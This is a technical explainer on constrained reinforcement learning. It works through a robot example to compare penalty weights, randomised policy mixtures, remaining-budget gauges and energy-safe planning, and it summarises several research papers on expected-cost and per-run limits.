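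Policies with the same penalised score V_r − λV_c lie on a line of slope λ. The best policy is where the highest such line touches the achievable region. This is normally a corner, but a line with a slope of 0.303 touches the whole edge from B to A. A cost limit is a vertical line, and the best policy that meets the limit lies where this line crosses the region's upper boundary. That point is a corner only if the limit equals the cost of a corner policy.

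The loss from using only corners depends on how far apart they are. If the robot also had a route with a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.35, that route's reward would be within 0.012 of the best mixture's under the cost limit of 0.4. If the extra route had a reward of only 0.50, it would lie just below the edge from B to A and wouldn't be optimal for any λ. It would still be the best choice without randomising, since it has a higher reward than route B and stays within the limit.

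*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that successor features are equivalent to the values used in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several rewards and learns their relative importance later. Researchers in that field look for a convex coverage set, a library of policies that contains a best policy for every weighting of the rewards. In the robot example, this set consists of the three corners.

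Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds such a set by looking for weights at which the best known policy changes. For the robot, it would first solve the task for reward alone, which gives route A, and for cost alone, which gives standing still. These two policies tie at λ = 0.81, so SFOLS solves the task there and finds route B. Route B ties with route A at 0.303 and with standing still at 6.56. Solving the task at those weights gives no better policy, so the set is complete.

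Alegre and colleagues prove that generalised policy improvement over a complete set of policies gives an optimal policy for any weighting, with no further training. In one test, a submarine on a 10 by 11 grid had to trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After SFOLS had learned three policies, combining them recovered all the others in the coverage set.

This theorem covers weightings of the rewards, not cost limits, but the same library is enough for limits if the agent can randomise. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set reach every efficient trade-off, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. To be efficient, a mixture has to combine policies that are neighbours on the boundary. The robot could also meet the limit of 0.4 by mixing route A with standing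 still, but it would earn only 0.324 instead of 0.532.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which every fixed set of penalty weights fails badly. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

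The agent can solve the problem by flipping a fair coin in each place to choose between the two available moves. Under this policy, it spends a third of its time in each place in the long run.

If weights replace the two requirements, the agent earns 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both weights are below 1, it returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the other two. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays forever in the place with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every place is worth the same, so every policy is optimal and the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

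The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can play anything and still break even on average. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her, so only the even mixture protects her. Similarly, many policies have the best penalised score at the optimal λ, but most of them break the limit or earn less reward than the limit allows.

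With a memory, the monitoring agent can also spend a third of its time in each place without randomizing, by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. An ordinary policy can't follow this cycle because it chooses actions based only on the current place. In R₁, for example, the agent must stay for one step and then leave, but an ordinary policy has no record of whether it has already stayed.

### Updating λ while the agent acts

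The remedy proposed by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gives the agent a memory of this kind. As the previous section described, their policy takes λ as an input, and the agent keeps updating λ after training, using the costs it measures. For the monitoring problem, if λ₁ starts at zero and the update never has to stop it from going negative, then

λ₁ = (η/T₀) × (a third of the steps so far − steps spent in R₁),

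where T₀ is the number of steps between updates. λ₁ therefore records how much time the agent still owes R₁. When the debt is large enough, the agent goes there and stays until it has paid.

Theorem 1 is the exact form of the guarantee from the previous section. For a cost c with a limit b per step, it promises with probability one that

lim (1/T)(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}) ≤ b.

It also guarantees an expected long-run average reward of at least P* − ηB²/2, where P* is the best average reward within the limit and B is the largest possible difference between c and b. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the expected average reward falls at most 0.005 per step below P*.

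The theorem applies to the sequence of actions and doesn't guarantee that the policy converges. In the monitoring problem, the agent's probability of staying in R₁ kept jumping between 0 and 1, even after nearly 1,000 periods of ten steps each. Its share of time in R₁ was wrong in every period but averaged a third over all periods.

This guarantee holds only while the updates continue. If they stop when λ₁ is the larger weight and above 1, the agent stays in R₁ and never visits R₂ again. Waiting for λ to settle before stopping doesn't help, because λ settles at the value where all the policies tie.

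In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. However, these requirements take up only half of the agent's time, and it had no other reward to pursue. The test therefore shows that the updates can satisfy several requirements, but not how much reward the agent would lose by meeting them.

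Some later work applies this idea to systems that run continuously, where long-run averages make sense. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) uses it for wireless networks. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier method for mobile networks that discards the multiplier after training and keeps a fixed policy. For teams of agents, *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) finds that the remaining violation shrinks with a smaller step size for λ or a policy class that can represent better policies. A frozen agent's policy class is fixed, so its user can change only the step size.

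An FB agent can replace the policy that takes λ as an input, and it switches behavior without delay when λ changes. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy and λ together on the monitoring problem, the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to react after λ₁ passed 1.

The theorem asks for more than this, however:

- Each policy must be the best one for its λ, but FB agents maximise discounted reward, while the theorem concerns undiscounted averages.
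- The agent or its user must be able to measure the cost during operation. A robot that can't detect when it is in X can't update λ.
- The measured costs must be unbiased, although Calvo-Fullana and colleagues relax this assumption if the periods between updates are long enough.

A robot that crosses the room once gets nothing from a long-run guarantee. If it crosses many times, though, the user can treat each crossing as one period. With a limit of 0.4, η = 1 and the expected cost of each route, the first 12 crossings are

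A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, B, A.

After 20 crossings, the robot has taken route A nine times, and its average cost is 0.401. Choosing route A at random with probability 0.449 gives the same long-run average cost but is less regular. In about one in eight sets of 20 crossings, the robot would take route A at least 12 times, for an average cost of 0.51 or more.

### Choosing a policy at random before each run

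A coin has the advantage of working from the first run, without any measurements. The search for λ already supplies the two policies, because a λ just below 0.303 gives route A and one just above it gives route B. If their estimated costs are C_A and C_B, the robot should choose route A with probability

p = (b − C_B)/(C_A − C_B).

The agent draws one of the two policies before the run and follows it throughout. If it drew again at every step, it could turn back halfway along a route, and its expected cost would no longer be the average of the two policies' expected costs.

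Averaging the two task vectors doesn't mix their policies. The vectors for λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4 average to the vector for λ = 0.3, and with that vector the robot takes route A every time.

The probability p is only as accurate as the cost estimates. If both estimates are 20% too low, the formula gives 58% instead of 45%, and the true expected cost is 0.5.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to mixtures in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. One is that the agent has to store every policy produced during training. This hardly matters for a pretrained agent because its policies differ only in z. It needs to store two z vectors for a single limit, and at most m + 1 for m limits.

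Their other, more serious objection is that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice, so the policy the agent draws may exceed the limit by a lot. Whenever the robot draws route A, it incurs a cost of 0.81, about twice the limit, so a mixture is unsuitable for a user who wants every run to stay within 0.4.

Some users will object to the coin itself. The 2014 survey gives the example of a patient's treatment, where a random choice may be inappropriate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the problem of accountability, for instance when an autonomous car makes a random decision. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. The post proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. (This applies to policies without memory, which always take the same action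 in the same state.)

The right probability also depends on where the runs start. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent in the left of two states can stay, or move right for one unit of reward and one unit of damage. Runs that start on the right earn one unit of safety credit. If every run starts on the left, the agent must never move. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, the agent can move in a third of those that start on the left, because the credit offsets the damage. A probability that meets the limit for one set of starting positions can therefore break it for another, and it may meet the limit by letting safe runs offset dangerous ones.

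### Merging the mixture into one policy

The agent can also randomise its individual actions instead of choosing between complete policies. For any mixture, there is a single stochastic policy with the same expected reward and cost. Let ν(s,a) be the expected discounted time that the mixture spends taking action a in state s, and ν(s) the total for that state. The single policy is

π(a|s) = ν(s,a)/ν(s).

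If the robot's two routes separate at the first step and don't cross again before the goal, this policy takes the first step of route A with probability 0.449 and then continues along whichever route it is on.

An FB agent contains estimates of the quantities in this formula. Up to a factor that cancels, the time that route A's policy spends in s is m_A(s) = F(s₀,a_A,z_A)ᵀB(s), where a_A is its first action. In state s, the agent can then follow π_{z_A} with probability

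p·m_A(s) / (p·m_A(s) + (1−p)·m_B(s)),

and π_{z_B} otherwise. This requires F and B to be accurate, and Bagatella and colleagues report that weights computed from the same product are often poor. Merging the policies doesn't make single runs any safer, either. The robot still crosses X on 45% of them.

Other methods train a stochastic policy directly. Lu and colleagues do this by adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. At λ = 0.303, all mixtures of routes A and B have the same score under the ordinary Lagrangian, but the quadratic term lowers the score of every mixture whose cost differs from 0.4, so only the correct mixture is optimal. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy their method produces comes within ε of both the best reward and the limit. In environments small enough for a table, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, or a million for ε = 0.1, ignoring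 constant factors. Earlier methods with a similar guarantee, including the one by Ding, Wei and colleagues in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, instead regularise both the policy and λ.

None of this transfers directly to a frozen FB agent. The formula for z requires a reward function, but no fixed reward function can express the quadratic term, because that term depends on the policy's total expected cost. Even with another way to find z, an ordinary FB agent may not contain a suitable stochastic policy.

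### How Soft FB learns stochastic policies

Bagatella and colleagues show this with an environment with one state and two actions. Let d = 2 and let B be the identity matrix, so z is the list of the two rewards. The policy π_z takes the action with the higher reward. This satisfies every condition for an exact FB representation, but the agent has only two policies, and both are deterministic. If the objective is to maximize the entropy of the actions, each policy scores 0, while choosing between the actions with equal probability scores log 2, or about 0.69. The same agent would fail if one action earned a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and the user allowed an average cost of 0.5.

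Soft FB changes what the agent learns during pretraining. It adds a bonus for randomness to every reward, and the agent chooses actions with probability

π_z(a|s) ∝ exp(F(s,a,z)ᵀz + expected future bonus).

The policy is more likely to choose better actions, but every action has some chance of being chosen. The length of z sets how random the policy is. In the practical version, the policy is uniformly random when z has length 0 and becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1.

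Their existence theorem covers any objective f that is a differentiable function of the time the policy spends in each state-action pair. If training is exact, then for every ε > 0 there is a z whose policy comes within ε of the best possible score. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the best policy for f and, in every state, replace a small share α of its choices with uniformly random actions. Every action now has a positive probability.
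2. Use the logarithm of these probabilities as a reward function. With the bonus for randomness, the new policy is optimal for this reward, so Soft FB must contain it.
3. The change of policy shifts the distribution of discounted time by at most 2α/(1−γ). Since f is continuous, a small enough α changes the score by less than ε.

The theorem does not provide a way to find z. Bagatella and colleagues draw 1,024 random 50-dimensional vectors, estimate each policy's score from generated states, and keep the best one. A uniform draw from a ball with that many dimensions nearly always lands close to the surface. Only about five of the 1,024 vectors would be shorter than 0.9, so the search would try few highly random policies. For a single cost limit, a more focused search could take the direction of z from z_R − λz_C and vary only λ and the length.

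The randomness that Soft FB needs at a fork also affects the robot everywhere else. Suppose it chooses options in proportion to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature, and ignore the bonus for future randomness. The table shows what happens if λ is set so that the robot takes route A on 45% of runs:

| | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| λ needed | 0.317 | 0.304 |
| Share of route A if λ is 0.01 too high | 41% | 16% |
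| Likelihood of a wasted step on route B, relative to a useful one | 44% | 0.03% |

At the higher temperature, the robot wastes a lot of time, and its random moves could take it into X when it is nearby. At the lower temperature, it moves efficiently, but a tiny error in λ or in the estimated values ruins the mixture. Choosing between the two policies with a coin flip before each run avoids this trade-off, because both policies stay deterministic.

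The form of the policy adds another restriction. In the experiments, Soft FB draws its actions from a bell curve squashed into the permitted range. If routes A and B start in different directions, such a policy generally can't sample both directions without also sampling those in between.

### Soft FB on constrained tasks

In the constrained task described earlier, the agent picks a point and must spend less than 90% of its time near the goal. A stochastic policy suits this task because a deterministic policy spends either all of its time near the goal, which breaks the limit, or none, which earns no reward.

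| Source of the estimates | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| F and B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate generative model | 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.52 |

The best possible score is 1, and the intervals are meant to cover 95% of the uncertainty. Only Soft FB with a generative model had any success, so the agent needed both stochastic policies and good estimates.

The result comes from only three training runs, and its interval extends to 1.17, above the highest possible score. The mean of 0.65 and this interval would fit two runs that nearly solved the task, scoring about 0.97, and one that failed completely, scoring 0.

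The search makes such failures more likely because it favours policies just under the limit, which earn the most, and especially policies whose time at the goal it has underestimated. With 1,024 generated states, the estimate for a policy near the limit has a standard error of about 0.009. A policy that actually spends 91% of its time at the goal will therefore pass the test about one time in seven, even with a perfect generative model. Searching with a limit of 0.87 instead of 0.9 would leave a margin of about three standard errors.

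Bagatella and colleagues tested a different constraint on simulated robots and a maze, with five training runs per method. The agent's goal was to move as fast as possible in one direction, but its velocity sometimes had to be negative.

| | Random FB policy | FB with generative model | Soft FB with generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.13 ± 0.22 | 0.23 ± 0.32 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |
| Cheetah | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
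| Quadruped | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Maze | −0.01 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

The intervals for FB and Soft FB overlap in all four environments. Searching clearly beat a random policy only in the maze, where ordinary FB did about as well as Soft FB. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be good enough for some of these tasks. This is likely, since one brief backward movement satisfies the constraint. These tests therefore provide little evidence about a robot that has to give up reward to stay within a budget.

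### Whether the theorem covers a hard limit

An objective that equals the reward when V_c ≤ b and 0 otherwise is discontinuous at V_c = b. It is therefore not differentiable there, so the existence theorem doesn't cover it as stated.

One solution is to subtract a multiple of the squared excess, max(V_c − b, 0)², which is differentiable. The theorem then applies, but the best policy for this objective may exceed the limit slightly. The theorem also holds for a penalty proportional to the excess, which has a kink at the limit, because the proof uses only continuity. If the weight on the excess is larger than λ*, the best policy for that objective stays within the limit. But the theorem guarantees only a policy whose score is close to the best, and that policy could still exceed the limit slightly.

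Aiming below the limit solves this problem. For the robot, the best mixture with a cost of 0.39 earns 0.529, only 0.003 less than the best mixture at 0.4. With a discount of 0.9, adding the small share α of random actions from the proof raises the expected cost by at most 200α, so α = 0.00005 keeps it within 0.4. An exact Soft FB agent therefore contains a policy that stays within the hard limit and earns almost the maximum. The same argument works whenever some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

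It fails when the limit is zero. Every Soft FB policy with a z shorter than 1 gives each action a positive probability, so even a robot that should stand still will occasionally take a step, and a robot that can reach X will sometimes enter it.

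## Budgets that must hold on every run

A robot has 10 units of energy in its battery, and the shortest route to its goal goes through a door. Nine times out of ten the door is open, and the trip needs 8 units. Otherwise the robot has to take a detour, and the trip needs 20. The average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2 units, so the plan meets a limit of 10 on expected energy use, but the battery runs out on one run in ten.

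Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a ramp is also available and always uses exactly 10 units. With a limit of 9.5 on expected cost, the robot would have to reject the ramp, which always works, but could still choose the door. A penalty has the same flaw. With the reward R − λC, the average penalty is 9.2λ for the door and 10λ for the ramp, so if both routes earn the same R, the robot prefers the door for every positive λ.

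McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy that is optimal under an expected-cost limit can exceed a per-run budget by any amount, and that lowering the limit until the policy complies can reduce the reward by any amount. In their setting, the total cost so far must stay within the budget at every step of every run. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end is enough. If some costs are negative, as when a car refuels, the intermediate steps matter too, because the car can't run on fuel it hasn't bought yet.

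### Why the agent has to know what is left

Suppose the first half of a trip uses either 4 or 8 of the robot's 10 units of energy, with equal probability. The robot can then make a delivery, which uses 5 units and earns a reward of 1, or stop, using no more energy. If it observes its battery level, it delivers whenever it has 6 units left and earns 0.5 on average. If it observes only its position, it has to treat both cases alike, so it can stay within the budget on every run only by never delivering.

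If the delivery were worth 1,000, ignoring the battery would lose 500. McMahan and Zhu prove that this loss has no upper limit, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

A frozen agent can't adjust its actions to the remaining battery level unless its state happened to include that level during pretraining. Otherwise, for a fixed z, an FB agent takes the same action at the halfway point whether it has 6 units left or 2.

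Per-run budgets are simpler than expected-cost limits in that they don't require the agent to randomise. If a random policy never exceeds the budget, every action it might take is compatible with the budget. The agent can therefore always take the best of those actions, and McMahan and Zhu prove that it then gets at least as much reward as the random policy.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

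Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent a gauge. The state gets an extra number e, which starts at the budget b. After a step with cost c, it becomes

e ← (e − c)/γ.

The division by γ accounts for discounted costs. Battery use isn't discounted, so γ is 1 and e is the energy left. Sootla and colleagues also set γ to 1 in their experiments.

The method then changes the reward so that the agent receives its usual reward while e is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step once e is negative. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this modified problem. If n is infinite and some policy avoids the penalty entirely, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one and earns the most reward of all policies that do.

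In practice n has to be finite, so the agent may accept a small chance of running out of budget in exchange for more reward. Making n very large causes other problems. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems during training.

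Jiang and colleagues record the cost so far instead of the remaining budget. A run that stays within the budget has no penalty, and a run that exceeds it has a penalty of λ times its whole cost. The door then has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 20λ = 2λ and the ramp has none, so the robot now correctly chooses the ramp for any positive λ.

To keep the probability of exceeding the budget below δ, their bound on λ from the earlier section becomes

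λ ≥ (best reward with no budget − best reward that always complies)/(δ × budget).

If the two rewards are 1 and 0.6, the budget is 10 and the tolerance δ is 0.01, λ must be at least 4. Making δ ten times smaller makes the required λ ten times larger, and if δ is zero, λ must be infinite. The paper's gridworld and highway experiments tested limits on expected cost, so they provide little evidence about single runs.

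Sootla and colleagues did look at single runs, training each method with five random seeds and testing the policies on 100 runs. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, three algorithms with the gauge stayed within the budget on every test run, while the versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it on some. In a harder Safety Gym task, a few runs with the gauge still exceeded the budget.

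A limit on expected cost can allow many individual runs to exceed it, even when nothing about the movement is random. On the double pendulum, the methods with this kind of limit met it on average over starting positions, because low costs from some positions offset costs above the limit from others.

Removing the gauge from the double-pendulum agent made it overcautious. It used much less than its budget and performed much worse, as in the delivery example. Removing the gauge did little harm in the swing-up task. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any moment was similar across runs. A frozen agent without a gauge may therefore be adequate if its energy use is predictable from its position.

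A designer can also add a battery gauge, e, to a zero-shot agent's state before pretraining. The battery is then empty in the states with e below zero, and a user can forbid those states in the same way as X. If the battery level does not affect how the robot moves, this needs no new data, because the designer can copy each stored run with several starting levels and calculate e from the recorded energy use.

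The agent then has to represent a sharp edge at e = 0, which is hard with a small d, as an earlier section explained. Each further budget also adds a dimension to the state, which Sootla and colleagues list as a limitation. Most importantly, the designer has to know which cost the gauge will count, because an energy gauge is no use to someone who wants to limit the number of steps in X.

### Recomputing λ during the run

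A user can give a frozen agent a substitute for the gauge by keeping the count outside the agent and changing z:

1. Subtract the measured cost so far from the budget.
2. From the current state, find the smallest λ for which the estimated future cost of the policy fits within the rest.
3. Follow z_R − λz_C for one step, measure its cost, and start again.

This works for any reward and any cost that the agent can represent. It also avoids a problem with SFT-CoP, whose fixed limit could make the robot abandon route B after one step. In that example, the update rule of Sootla and colleagues would raise the limit from 0.07 to 0.07/0.9 ≈ 0.078, and the robot would stay on route B.

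Calvo-Fullana and colleagues update λ during operation too, but their λ reflects accumulated budget overruns from all earlier periods. It may be high after a trip that used a lot of energy, even though the robot has just recharged. Sootla and colleagues likewise argue that λ is a poor indicator of danger within an episode, and that an agent can instead track how much of the budget it has used.

The first difficulty is discounting, which also affected the warning signal in FB-safe. With a discount of 0.9, a 20-step detour that uses one unit of charge per step is estimated to use 8.8 units, so it appears to fit within a 10-unit battery. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate is 18.2 units, which rules the detour out.

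The other difficulty remains even with perfect, undiscounted estimates. Suppose the door is the only way to the goal. The robot uses 3 units to reach a junction and 3 more to reach the door, where it finds out whether the door is open. From there the goal is 2 units away through the door or 14 by the detour.

At the junction, the robot has 7 units left and expects to use 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 17 = 6.2, so it continues. If the door turns out to be shut, it has 4 units left, but the detour needs 14 and going back to the start needs 6. The robot can't do either within its budget, even though it passed the test at every earlier step.

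The Safe SAC algorithm of Jiang and colleagues uses a similar test. It allows only actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is within the limit. As a precaution, it uses the higher of two learned estimates of future cost, but both are averages over possible futures.

If standing still uses none of the budget, the user can easily enforce the budget by blocking any action that could use more than what is left. McMahan and Zhu show that when an action that uses no budget is always available, this one-step check blocks nothing that a compliant policy could do. The robot would stop at the shut door with its 4 units unused. It would never exceed the budget, but it would fail to reach its goal on one run in ten.

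A spending limit may work like this, but a battery usually doesn't, because most robots use energy even when they stand still. A robot that has to return to a charger needs to turn back while it still has enough energy for the trip.

### One policy for many limits

When the state includes the gauge, the budget is the starting value of e, so one policy can serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. These agents performed about as well as agents trained for those budgets, but some runs exceeded the limit. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 were more reliable.

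The method of Jiang and colleagues builds the limit into the training reward. A user could still request a lower limit by starting the cost counter above zero. If the counter started at 4, an agent trained for a budget of 10 would behave roughly as if its budget were 6.

Sequence models instead choose actions in a way that resembles text prediction. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a network trained to predict the next action in recorded runs. Its inputs are the recent states and actions, a target for the reward still to collect, and a target for the cost still to incur. At test time, the user sets the cost target to the limit. After each step, the program subtracts the cost just measured, so the target equals the remaining budget.

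Ideally, CDT chooses actions as the data-collecting agent did in runs that ended with exactly the requested reward and cost. If the user requests a high reward at a low cost and the data contain few such runs, CDT has little to imitate.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts a number on this. Let α be the probability that the data-collecting agent achieves the requested pair, H the length of a run, and ε the chance per step that the environment does something unexpected. The mismatch between the targets and the result is then at most a constant times

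ε(1/α + 2)H².

With α = 0.01, H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this is 102 times the constant, while the largest possible reward in the proof is 100. The bound is therefore useful only in almost deterministic environments. The printed inequality also limits how far the cost can fall below the target, but a user needs a limit on how far it can rise above it. The text describes the bound as covering the mismatch in general, and a similar argument would probably limit the rise too.

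The paper's own method, RCDT, keeps CDT's inputs and changes its training in three ways. It gives more weight to recorded runs with high rewards and low costs. It rewards actions with a high learned Q-value. It also subtracts λ times a learned estimate of future cost, and adjusts λ with the usual dual update towards a fixed reference level. At test time, λ is not used, and the user changes only the cost target.

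The tests compared RCDT with nine other methods on DSRL, a set of benchmarks with recorded runs of simulated robots and cars. They covered 34 tasks, with three cost limits per task and five random seeds. The table gives average scores for four of the methods. A reward of 1 matches the best run's reward in the data, and a cost below 1 is within the limit.

| | Safety Gym: reward, cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
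|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | 0.59, 0.95 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| CDT | 0.55, 1.09 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.40, 0.95 |
| TraC | 0.46, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| FISOR | 0.42, 3.81 | 0.39, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.08 |

RCDT's average cost was below the limit on 29 of the 34 tasks, compared with 23 for CDT. TraC, which learns to imitate good runs and avoid bad ones, was below the limit on 30, but it needed a separate model for each limit and earned less reward. FISOR, which looks for the largest region where the agent can stay safe, also needed separate models. It was very cautious on two of the benchmarks and far over the limit on the third.

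The penalty seems worthwhile. On a simulated swimming robot, removing it raised the cost from 0.46 to 0.82 of the limit without raising the reward. The training data also matter. Removing the 40% of runs with the highest rewards from a hopping robot's training set lowered RCDT's reward from 0.80 to 0.46 and raised its cost from 0.45 to 0.74.

These results concern expected costs. The scores are averaged over runs and over three different limits, so the door route could score well on this benchmark. Averaging over limits can also hide violations, as it did in Min's tests. RCDT's cost target falls as the agent incurs costs, but nothing stops the agent from continuing after the target reaches zero.

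All of these methods need cost labels in training, as noted earlier for RCDT. Sootla and colleagues use the labels to update the gauge, Jiang and colleagues use them to update the counter, and the sequence models use them to calculate their targets. The policies that can accept a new budget after training therefore can't accept a new cost function zero-shot. Recomputing λ with an FB agent avoids the need for cost labels in training, but it can't guarantee that a single run stays within the budget.

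An agent that observes its remaining budget can also commit many violations during training, because it learns from running out of budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces these violations by adjusting the starting budget during training, using either a simple feedback controller or a second learning algorithm.

### How hard it is to plan exactly

Finding the best policy for a per-run budget can be difficult even when the user knows exactly how the environment works. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Suppose an agent is offered one item per step, and the weight limit is its budget. Taking an item earns its value as a reward and uses up its weight from the budget. Finding the best policy then means solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With two budgets,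 even finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard.

The best achievable reward can also change abruptly. If the ramp is the only route and it uses 10.01 units instead of 10, a robot with a budget of 10 per run can no longer reach its goal. If the limit of 10 applied to expected cost instead, the robot could still take the ramp on 99.9% of runs and stand still on the rest. Small errors in the estimated cost therefore matter much more under a per-run budget.

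McMahan and Zhu give an exact method for a known environment:

1. Start with the initial state and a total cost of 0.
2. For every state and total found so far, keep only the actions that can't take the total over the budget on this step.
3. Add every new pair of state and total that these actions can lead to, and continue to the last step.
4. Treat each pair as a state of its own and solve the resulting problem without a constraint.

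If no action can be taken in some pair, the solution avoids that pair. The amount of computation depends on how many different totals can occur. A battery with a capacity of 10 whole units has only 11 levels, so it is easy to handle. In one test, every step offered a choice between a free action and one with a random cost between 0 and 1, so the number of totals could double at every step. The exact method took around a minute for 15 steps.

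Rounding each cost down to a multiple of ℓ reduces the number of totals, but the plan can then exceed the budget by at most ℓ times the number of steps. Limiting that excess to 1 unit over a 50-step run requires ℓ = 0.02, which gives about 5,000 levels for a battery of 100. In another test, a rounded version planned 100 steps in 2 seconds.

To keep the real total within the budget, the user can subtract the largest possible rounding error from the budget before planning. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, this lost very little reward even in the worst cases. But it can lose a lot when a good option only just fits. For example, subtracting a margin of 0.1 from a battery of 10 would force the robot to give up the ramp.

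### Batteries and charging stations

*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of the problem that is much easier to solve. A consumption MDP is an ordinary MDP in which every action uses a known, whole number of units of battery charge. Some states are charging stations, which refill the battery to capacity. The agent must never run out of charge.

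A limit on expected total consumption doesn't ensure that a budget holds on every run. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022) point out in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* that an agent can meet such a limit and still run out of the resource between two recharges.

The method finds, for each state s, the smallest battery level E(s) from which the agent can be certain of reaching a station:

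E(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + max over s′ of E(s′)],

where c(s,a) is the energy that action a uses and s′ ranges over the states it might lead to. The maximum is there because the agent has to survive the worst outcome. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, solve the equation by setting E to 0 at the stations and to infinity elsewhere, then applying the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. They also discard any station from which the next one is out of reach on a full battery, and repeat the calculation without it.

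An action is energy-safe if the current battery level is at least the value in the square brackets. If the agent starts with at least E(s) and takes only energy-safe actions, it never runs out of energy.

Suppose there are stations at the robot's start and goal. Moving from the junction to either the start or the door uses 3 units. From the door, returning to the junction uses 3 units, going through uses 2 if the door is open, and taking the detour uses 14.

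| | Junction | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

In the first round, the detour is the only known way to reach a station from the shut door. In the second, the method finds that going back through the junction takes only 3 + 3 = 6 units, so going on from the junction to the door requires 3 + 6 = 9 units.

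With a battery of 10, the robot arrives at the junction with 7 units, so going on isn't energy-safe and it has to turn back. With a battery of 12, it arrives with 9 and can continue. If the door is open, it reaches the goal with 4 units to spare. If the door is shut, it gets back to the start with exactly 0, recharges and tries again. If the door has an independent 90% chance of being open on each attempt, the robot will eventually reach the goal with probability one.

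An example by Blahoudek and colleagues has a similar threshold. From one state, an agent with a capacity of 20 units can use 2 to reach a recharging station or 5 to try for its target. If the attempt fails, the agent will have used 10 units in total by the time it gets to a station. It should try for the target when it has at least 10 units and recharge when it has between 2 and 9. An agent that always took the same action in that state, however many units it had left, would either run out or never reach the target.

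These rules take little memory because each one covers a whole range of battery levels. For a grid of 104 positions and a battery with 1,000 levels, storing every combination of position and level would need 104,000 states. The method of Blahoudek and colleagues needs only one value of E per position, plus a few thresholds. They prove that its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model and the number of digits in the capacity. In the 2020 paper, they tested it on a model of an electric vehicle in the streets of Manhattan.

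This doesn't contradict the hardness result of McMahan and Zhu. The knapsack problem is hard because it asks for the policy with the highest reward, whereas Blahoudek and colleagues ask whether an agent can reach its target with certainty and without running out. Ajdarów and colleagues want both safety and a low expected cost of reaching the goal. They first calculate which actions are energy-safe, then let an approximate planner choose among those.

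The user of a frozen agent could divide the work in the same way. The values of E don't depend on the reward, so the user can calculate them once and use them on any task to check whether the agent's actions are energy-safe. When the agent chooses an action that isn't, the robot has to take one that is. This check is a kind of shield, which a later section discusses.

It can't just switch to the agent's own policy for reaching the charger, because E(s) assumes the lowest-energy way back and the agent may use more. If the agent needs 8 units to return from the shut door instead of 6, the threshold at the junction rises from 9 to 11. The user can either calculate E for the agent's actual route or use the energy model to choose the return actions.

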